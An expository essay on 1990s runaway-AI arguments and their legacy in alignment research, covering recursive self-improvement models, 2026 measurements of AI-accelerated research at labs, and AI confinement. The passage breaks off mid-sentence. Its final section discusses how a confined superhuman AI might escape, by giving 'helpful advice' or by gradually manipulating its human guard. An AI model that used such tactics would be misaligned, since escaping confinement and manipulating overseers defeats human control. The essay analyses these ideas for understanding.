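# Runaway-AI arguments of the 1990s and what remains of them in AI alignment

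## The 1990s arguments and who made them

In the 1990s a few writers argued that people would struggle to control a machine more intelligent than themselves. They said it would redesign itself to become even more intelligent, escape any confinement its makers devised, and resist any attempt to switch it off. They made this case in a talk at a NASA symposium, a popular book, the first issue of a new journal and many messages to one e-mail list. The best AI systems of the time could each do only one thing, such as play chess or take dictation.

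Much of this now belongs to alignment, the research on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment researchers still work on recursive self-improvement (a loop in which AI helps build AI that is better at building AI) and on whether people could confine a very capable system or switch it off. They have dropped or reworked three other ideas from the same texts: that the danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware, that the date can be predicted from trends in computer hardware, and that a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task, would be benevolent.

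The worry about runaway AI is older than the 1990s. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, argued that a machine that beat every person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He said the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

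### The writers and where they published

A conference talk did much to popularize the term "singularity". Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in March of that year at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge, who worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling" at the idea.

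Vinge's 1993 essay is only partly about AI. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building a mind from nothing. He wrote that the aftermath could be "pretty bad", and named human extinction as one possibility.

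Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, wrote for a general audience. Salon (1999) introduced him as the futurist the British media were most likely to quote, and said he was building computer implants for his own body. His book *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March 1997. The next day, Warwick (1997) summarised its argument in *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article in *Times Higher Education*. He wrote that people dominate the earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, that machines will overtake them, and that "a life of slavery" may follow. The argument relies on analogy and has almost no technical content, but it still reached a wide audience. Andrew (1999), reviewing *In the Mind of the Machine*, a slightly revised edition of the book, mentioned the attention that Warwick's views and robots had received in the press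 and on the BBC.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing the brain does and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. The paper was the first in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, a new journal for people who wanted to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) said that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI. But he thought it read like a chapter from a popular book, and he complained that Moravec had not tried to answer the obvious objections.

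Five days after the date on Hanson's comments, Nick Bostrom passed the news to the Extropians e-mail list in *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper* (1998). The list had been running since 1991 and belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More had founded to promote a strongly optimistic and mostly libertarian transhumanism. Members discussed cryonics, nanotechnology, Mars and politics as well as AI. Bostrom was then a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen in 1998, was publishing designs for a self-improving AI on his own web pages.

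The list's most organized attempt to discuss the subject came that September. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined anything, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and anyone on the list could join in for two weeks. Good and Moravec were invited but were not among the thirteen, and Warwick's name is not on the invitation list. Before the two weeks were up, Hanson conceded that Vinge's concept was too loose to hold a discussion together, since it seemed to amount to big changes arriving along with superhuman minds. Yudkowsky posted a parody in biblical verse in which each participant sees the singularity in terms of their own profession.

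*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* began with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private, and although some from 1996 and 1997 are now online, earlier ones are not. The archive can therefore show that someone held a view in 1998, but seldom who held it first. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, an early post that survives, Bostrom (1997) warned against assuming that human psychology would carry over to superintelligences. His best-documented exchange with Yudkowsky on the same theme came almost two years later.

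Later recollections cannot fill the gap. Several members became known for opinions about AI that they formed afterwards, and people's newer views tend to color their memory of their old ones. A name on a list of members, such as Marvin Minsky's or Julian Assange's, is not evidence of what that person argued. Even Vinge's essay needs some care, because it circulates in two wordings. In the symposium text, a captive mind frees itself by giving its captors "helpful advice". In the other version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, it only devises a way to escape.

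### Who held which claim

Writers in the 1990s did not share a single position on runaway AI, and the table sorts the main ones by claim. K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued in the 1980s that people could use superhuman machines safely by constraining them with rules or confining them physically. Max More took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion and doubted that change would come as fast as predicted.

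| Claim | Who asserted it | Who doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves AI leads to a runaway | Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky | Hanson and More, mainly on how fast it would go |
| Confinement will fail | Vinge | Drexler |
| People may be unable to switch an advanced AI off | Warwick | No known objection from the others |
| The danger comes when machines "wake up" | Vinge | Warwick; Bostrom left consciousness out of his definition |
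| Hardware trends show roughly when | Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom | Hanson, of Moravec's case; Vinge himself, in part |
| A superintelligence would be moral | Yudkowsky | Bostrom; Vinge and Warwick expected harm |

Few of these writers stay on the same side from one question to the next. Vinge and Warwick were both gloomy about the outcome, but Vinge wrote of machines waking up, while Warwick thought machines might never be conscious in the way humans are and would overtake people regardless. In his *FAQ* for the list, Bostrom (1998) likewise defined a superintelligence purely by performance, as an intellect that "greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", and left open whether it would have experiences.

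Bostrom agreed with the optimists about when superhuman AI would arrive, but not about whether it would be moral. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made the case for expecting it within the first third of the twenty-first century. In December 1998 he told Yudkowsky that he was not at all certain that being superintelligent implied being moral, and that people should therefore build strong moral drives into such machines. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted an AI that sought out correct answers, including moral ones, and he thought a fixed set of human values was more likely to lead to disaster. Bostrom (1998) maintained his position the next day, proposing that people define a morality that prizes human survival and then give the machine a strong desire to live by it.

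The table also makes people look more settled in their views than they were. Yudkowsky welcomed a runaway, but in that same message he wrote that he hoped and prayed a superintelligence would converge on the right morality. In his 1998 replies, Vinge admitted that his scenarios, taken together, were inconsistent. He expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He also said that if none of it happened, the most likely reason would be the difficulty of making very large software systems work.

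The empty cell on the off switch is weak evidence that anyone agreed with Warwick. His newspaper article and the Extropians' debate had different readers, and the others may never have addressed his version of the point.

### Hand-written programs and trained models

These writers mostly thought of AI as a program written by hand. The landmark was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had worked out with help from grandmasters. Moravec estimated that its specialized chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). For tasks other than chess, the machine had about 1,000 MIPS. Its makers had written down its objective, so nobody had to work out what it was.

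Moravec described a shift that was already under way. On slow computers the best programs were carefully hand-crafted, but at around 100 MIPS a program had so many parameters that a learning procedure could set them better than programmers could. In the late 1980s, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Ten years later the best of them learned everything from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, got its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec expected large computers "at the factory" to work through big training sets under careful human supervision and to reduce the results to settings that could be copied into robots. This is fairly close to how companies make AI now, except for the robots and perhaps the careful supervision.

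Bostrom wrote that nobody would have to program a superintelligence if it were built with a neural network, because it could learn from experience like a child. Vinge proposed a test for whether the singularity was coming. If the builders of very large systems turned from deterministic engineering to "biological approaches", it probably was, and within ten or fifteen years animals might provide the best vocabulary for describing the most powerful machines.

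Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about which goals to give an AI, or whether to give it any, but both assumed the programmer would decide. Yudkowsky began one argument in *Re: Posthuman mind control* (1999) with "I can write an AI that will operate without initial goals." Bostrom wanted moral drives built in.

A current model starts out as a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The network takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are random at first, so the early predictions are worthless.

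Pretraining makes them good. Developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, and at each position compare its prediction with the token that really came next. The aim is to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. A position adds about 0.69 to the loss if the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. An algorithm works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the total loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats this a great many times. The weights end up containing whatever patterns help with prediction, without anyone entering rules of grammar or facts about chess.

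A network that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, and the result may not be useful. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers and afterward apply reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a person, a second network that predicts what people would prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

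An agent is a model running in a loop. Ordinary software reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, such as opening a web page or running a program, and returns the results to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. What the agent can affect depends on what the software lets it reach.

People still write a lot of code for current models, including the training algorithm, the automatic checks and the agent's loop, but none of it corresponds to Deep Blue's scoring rules. Whatever plays that part in a current model is somewhere in the weights, and finding it is a research problem.

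## Recursive self-improvement

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He added that the first machine better than people at designing machines would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good gave a reason to expect each machine to improve on the one before, but he didn't say by how much, or how long the work would take. If the first machine scores 10 points for ability and each new one adds half as many points as the last, the improvements never stop but the total never reaches 20. Most of the later argument about recursive self-improvement is about the rate of improvement.

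In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that people solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads rather than over many generations. He expected machines to outpace people in the same way. Hal Finney (1998) added on the Extropians list that a computer's simulations could also be larger and more detailed than anything a person could keep in mind, and gave Deep Blue as an example. Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff", a jump from human-level intelligence to far beyond it in very little time, and imagined it happening across a network of many small processors.

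Yudkowsky (1999) turned the idea into an engineering project in *The Plan to Singularity*, which called for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had come up with things no person had thought of, in areas from game-playing to chip design. He aimed for 2010, preferably 2005, so that the AI would arrive before nanotechnological weapons.

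Yudkowsky expected the seed to need a huge amount of original, hand-written code, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. That view has held up poorly, but his commercial plan was much closer to what happened. He wrote that people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a human programmer is like a blind painter, and that source code ought to be the natural habitat of AI. The first product would be an intelligent debugger that made software cheaper to write. Its profits would attract an industry whose tools would help build the seed. AI companies did eventually sell coding assistants and use them to build AI, though about twenty years later than he had planned. By 2001 he had dropped much of the plan because he had decided that a small private team might manage the whole thing.

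### Doublings that take half as long each time

The best-known calculation of a runaway comes from Yudkowsky's web page *Staring Into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the page in *Sites* that November, and Hanson quoted the calculation on the list two years later.

Researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers as capable as those researchers take over the work, and that the next doubling again needs two years of thinking. After it they run twice as fast, so another two years' worth of thinking takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period:

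$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

At the end of each doubling, the computers are $4/(4-t)$ times as fast as they were at the start, where $t$ is the number of years elapsed. After ten doublings they are 1,024 times as fast, and less than a day and a half of the four years is left. Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it left out any improvement in the quality of the machines' thinking.

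The argument relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that every doubling takes the same two years of thought, no matter how many came before. The second is that only thinking takes time, so that on the last day whole generations of chips go from design to factory to working computer within hours.

Hanson looked for the effect in history and could not find it. If everybody's thinking matters, computing hardware should have improved faster as the population grew. But the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware's doubling time, and for most of history it had grown while hardware did not improve at all. If the thinking of hardware researchers is what matters, the growth in their numbers over half a century should have shortened the doubling time in proportion. Hanson thought it hadn't, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that putting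 lots of people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much.

Finney had suggested looking at total problem-solving power instead. If computing power kept growing, computers would provide more of that total than human brains within a few decades, and from then on the total might grow as fast as computing power did. Hanson found this plausible, but pointed out that it meant doubling about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He added that people had always had far more ideas than they could put into practice.

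Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that the loop already existed. Engineers used one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably couldn't have designed current chips without the earlier ones. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he asked. "I don't see why." In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time, and the chip industry had grown that way for decades with the loop in place.

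Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day and gave up the calculation, writing that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He was convinced instead by the prospect of nanotechnology, quantum computing, and gains in intelligence rather than speed. Given computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could have a machine with superhuman technological and scientific abilities running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Hanson had no way to check this prediction, although he could check the doubling times against history.

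### One project or a whole economy

The two men returned to the subject in late 2008, in a long exchange of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where both then wrote. By then they disagreed less about whether growth would speed up than about where it would happen.

Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. He argued that people had greatly improved their knowledge and tools while their brains stayed the same. An AI could improve its own intelligence, so past rates of progress were a poor guide to how fast it would advance. He also pointed to human evolution, where fairly small changes to an ape's brain had produced an animal that could go to the moon.

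Hanson thought the transition could be fast. He had studied how the doubling time of the world economy fell when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. If another change followed the same pattern, he calculated, an economy that doubled every fifteen years or so would soon double every week to a month. But he expected that growth to be spread across the economy, because improvements come from many people and firms that depend on each other for tools, parts and ideas. A project that tried to do everything alone would fall behind. He also thought intelligence was mostly accumulated content, and doubted that a few architectural insights would be decisive. In 1998 he had already said that AI seemed to need lots of little insights, whereas Yudkowsky was counting on a few big wins.

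So far Hanson has been closer to right about where progress would come from. It has come from several competing companies with thousands of staff, using enormous amounts of data and hardware. He was less accurate in expecting firms to build AI from specialized parts and trade them with each other. The companies train large general models, each of which can write code, read papers and plan experiments. That makes it easier to see how a single laboratory could automate most of its own research.

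### When the doublings speed up

Economists who study innovation have an equation that answers Sullivan's question, and researchers now use a version of it for AI. Let $S$ be the level of software, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and let $L$ be the research effort that goes into improving it:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and if it is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.4 times the growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ determines how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If it is 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

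Hanson's evidence from 1998, that the number of researchers kept growing but the doubling time didn't fall, amounts to a claim that $\beta$ is well above zero. The same reasoning gives a way to estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. For software to grow steadily while effort grows, the gains from extra effort must exactly cancel the rising difficulty, so the ratio equals the number of times software doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled over the same period. If effort doubled five times while software doubled six times, the ratio is 1.2.

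If AI does all the research, so that effort rises with the level of software and $L = S$, the growth rate becomes $c\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | What happens |
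|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 | 20.2 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | The same | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 | 5.8 years | Infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 2.0 years | Infinitely many doublings within 2 years |

The last row is Yudkowsky's series, with a first doubling of one year instead of two. The doubling times depend only on the difference between the exponents, so a lambda of 1 with a beta of 0 gives the same halving as the row's lambda of 2, which looks strange by itself because it means that twice the researchers do four times the work. Yudkowsky had assumed the lambda of 1 and beta of 0, since in his series every doubling took the same amount of thought. Software must have some limit, so the equation stops applying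 before growth becomes infinite.

The answer to Sullivan is that a loop is explosive if lambda is greater than beta. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, estimated the ratio of lambda to beta at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2, so it's unclear whether the doublings would get longer or shorter. They combined this with rough judgments about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. This gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

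The size of a speed-up depends on the values of lambda and beta, not only on their ratio. With a lambda of 1.2 and a beta of 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With 0.3 and 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time, and the acceleration would be hard to notice for years.

The main objection to the equation is that it has no place for computing power. AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the chips. A simple formula captures the worry. Let $K$ be the computing available for experiments, let $L$ be research labor, and let both equal 1 today:

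$$R = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{L} + \dfrac{0.5}{K}}$$

Ten times the labor raises research output $R$ to 1.8, and a thousand times raises it to just under 2. If AI research works roughly this way, automation could double the speed of progress, but further automation would add almost nothing until someone built more data centers.

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers would choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and get more out of the same chips by making the software more efficient. But the experiments that matter may have to get bigger as the best models do. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing. Labor seemed able to replace it quite easily when they counted total computing, but hardly at all when they measured computing relative to the size of the largest training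 runs.

### From a program to a laboratory

The loop these equations describe used to mean one program rewriting itself, but it now includes human researchers. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement need not involve a model changing its own code or weights, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. Models help researchers write code, design experiments and evaluate results, and the researchers then train a new model that is better at helping.

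A model that does AI research helps produce a successor rather than improving itself. The successor is a different set of weights and may not have the same goals. Training it may take months and a great deal of hardware. People also still do part of the research, so research effort ($L$) doesn't yet rise in step with the level of software ($S$). The assumption that $L = S$ describes a state the laboratories might eventually reach.

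AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses models to search for better algorithms, shows why a large improvement to one part of the work can have a small effect on the whole. It sped up a piece of matrix multiplication code used in Gemini's training by 23%, but total training time fell by only about 1% because that code had accounted for around a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve made AI training more efficient, which is a very weak form of recursive self-improvement.

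*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, described two views of the use of AI in AI companies. Some observers see it as a sign that fully automated research is coming, with rapid acceleration and a loss of human understanding and control. Others see it as a mundane extension of researchers' existing software tools. The disagreement is harder to follow because people use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. OpenAI uses the term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, while newspapers often keep it for an AI that designs its successor with no human help. By late 2026, all the big laboratories were using AI to accelerate AI development, but none had an AI designing its successor without human help.

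### Measurements inside the companies

The easiest way to measure AI's effect on engineers' productivity is to count code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

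Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research as a whole. He concluded that if the code was as good as before, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

His reasoning shows how coding and the rest of research limit each other. When coding becomes faster, researchers can write much more code, or write a bit more and spend the time they save on other things. Their choice depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma). In the version on its website, METR (2026) looked at the case where sigma is below roughly 0.5, so that more code is of little use without more of everything else. In that case, eight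 times the code implies that coding had become at least 23 times faster.

That figure is easy to reproduce for a researcher who used to spend half the day coding. If sigma is 0.5 and coding becomes $g$ times as fast, the researcher does best by spending a fraction $1/(1+\sqrt{g})$ of the day on code, and code output rises by a factor of $2g/(1+\sqrt{g})$. This factor is 8 when $g$ is about 23. Time for other work then rises from 50% to 83% of the day, and total output rises by a factor of 2.7. If sigma is 2, so that code substitutes easily for other work, coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast for the same eightfold rise in code output, and total output rises by a similar factor of 2.9.

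The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumption that coding took up half the day. If coding took a fifth of the day, and sigma is 1, eight times the code means only 1.5 times the output. If agents write longer or worse code than people did, even 1.5 is too high.

#### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR spent about eleven weeks on it. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and headcount, and internal surveys, and let it interview about fifteen key staff.

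The main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, Anthropic's version of one from the research group Epoch AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

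Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz thought that someone could still argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he wrote that this argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included.

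A company can also speed up progress by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a figure METR called uncertain. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

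Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model gave far higher numbers. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. If that figure is accurate, twelve times the effort produced 1.7 times the growth, which implies a lambda of about 0.2, or very steep diminishing returns. It's at least as likely that people are bad at judging their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. In a review that May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's earlier surveys and recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

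METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. If that is right, it counts against the simple formula in which fixed computing power soon halts progress. But METR wasn't confident in its assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

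Outsiders therefore have to take a lot on trust, although METR does not seem to have been protecting Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

A doubled rate of progress still falls short of an explosion. If a company gives all its researchers a very good tool, research effort goes up once, so the growth rate jumps and then falls back as improvements become harder to find. In a runaway, the rate keeps climbing because each model adds more to the research than the last one did. A year of data with an interval as wide as METR's isn't enough to tell which of the two is happening.

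It would help to know how much AI research AI does without people. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its model research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own, so the research Claude leads is probably not the hardest part. The researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, but this holds only if the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the earlier ones.

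#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two- to four-hour research tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

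OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If 60% of a team with the agents gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is also only an opinion, but it is far below twelve, perhaps because the question made people think about what they would have to give up. The researchers would part with a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing, as one would expect if experiments limit progress more than staffing does.

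Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which found no significant speed-up of the company's AI research from start to finish. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. Staff handed 7.5% of code changes entirely to agents in April and 11.9% in September, and the rest still needed a person's work. The assessment also drew on a survey of twelve senior staff, a very small sample.

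DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points per month after 1 April 2026, 30% faster than the previous 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, but about half a year of data could easily miss a real change of that size. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing. If Google's true speed-up were 1.3 times, it would match the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. The two laboratories' results are therefore closer than the descriptions "twice as fast" and "no significant speed-up" suggest.

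Google's leaders have described self-improvement more enthusiastically than its safety report does. In the same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next version of themselves. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up the laboratory's progress. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) covers the interview. He may have had newer evidence, because the laboratory had released more models since October. But neither that article nor Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) gives a measurement to compare with the October figures. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would continue to oversee the process because of concerns about losing control as the systems became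 more capable.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all of these cases, people and agents work together on the next model. Researchers came much closer to a seed AI in a preprint from November 2026, in which a model edited its own weights. The gains were small and did not accumulate over repeated rounds.

Yudkowsky imagined a program that could read its own source code and understand what each part was for. A language model can't do this with its weights. Even a model trained on every neural network textbook cannot identify what a particular weight inside it does. It can try a change and test the result, but ordinary training already does roughly this, with far more data and a reliable way to work out which direction to move each weight. Agents that write training code don't face this problem, because people wrote the earlier code and can explain it. That may be why self-improvement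 has got further in the laboratory's codebase than in the model itself.

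## Whether a more intelligent machine can be confined

If people can't stop a machine from surpassing them, they might still confine it and use only what it produces. Drexler proposed using rules or physical barriers to hold the machine while people examined its results. According to Vinge's 1993 essay, Drexler expected superhuman machines soon and considered them a threat to the existing order. Vinge called the proposal Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", but he didn't think either rules or physical barriers would work.

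### Vinge's two replies

Against physical barriers, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the captive lives through a year in about 32 seconds of the captors' time:

$$\frac{31{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds}}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 32 \text{ seconds}$$

If a captive machine thinks a million times faster than its captor, it has 19 years to plan its next message while the captor spends ten minutes reading the last one, and about 900 years while the captor sleeps for eight hours. Vinge had little doubt that after some years of its own time the machine would think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

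The captive's speed gives it less of an advantage than these numbers suggest, because news from outside still arrives at the captors' pace. It waits almost two years of its own time for an answer that takes them a minute. If an escape depends on what a particular guard is like, centuries of thought without new facts may not help much. The captors can also pause a computer program while they read its messages, whereas Vinge's captive goes on thinking.

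Vinge considered speed the lesser kind of superiority. He called a fast but otherwise human-like mind "weakly superhuman" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time if it ran a million times faster than a human. A dog's mind running at high speed, he wrote, might live a thousand years without reaching any human insight. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in kind, though he found it hard to say how. His argument about the house covers only the weaker case, but a stronger mind would presumably be at least as capable of escaping.

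Vinge considered built-in rules such as the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid robots to harm people. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competing developers would favor the more dangerous version. Similarly, he argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

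This argument depends on how much the rules limit what a machine can do. If they reduce its performance by 2%, many customers would probably accept the loss in exchange for a product that doesn't break the law on their behalf. If the rules take away most of what buyers are paying for, such as the ability to work for hours without asking permission, Vinge's prediction seems much more plausible. Unlike the argument from speed, this argument also applies to machines that are no faster or more intelligent than people.

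### A guard who talks to the machine

Yudkowsky thought the weak point in confining a more intelligent machine was the person guarding it. In December 1999 Ken Clements, another member of the Extropians list, wrote that he and others had found a way around every method they could think of for preventing runaway AI. Yudkowsky answered that the problem looks worse the smarter you are. He imagined guarding a "mild transhuman" with sixteen times a person's processing power and four times his own intelligence, running on an isolated computer that could only print text on a screen. If he started out absolutely determined to keep it there, he thought the two of them might be evenly matched. But if he let it talk to him and didn't smash the computer with a sledgehammer, he thought he would eventually fail to contain it.

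He thought he knew enough cognitive science to resist a direct appeal or a single brilliant argument, and to destroy the computer if he noticed anything peculiar happening to his mind. But he worried that a long series of influences, each too small to notice, would remove his determination before he realized he was losing it. He thought he would have no chance against anything much more capable than his mild example. He was also an unusual choice of guard, because he believed that releasing the AI would be the right thing to do.

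A little arithmetic shows why "eventually" matters. If each conversation carries the same independent probability $p$ that the guard gives in, the chance of at least one release in $n$ conversations is

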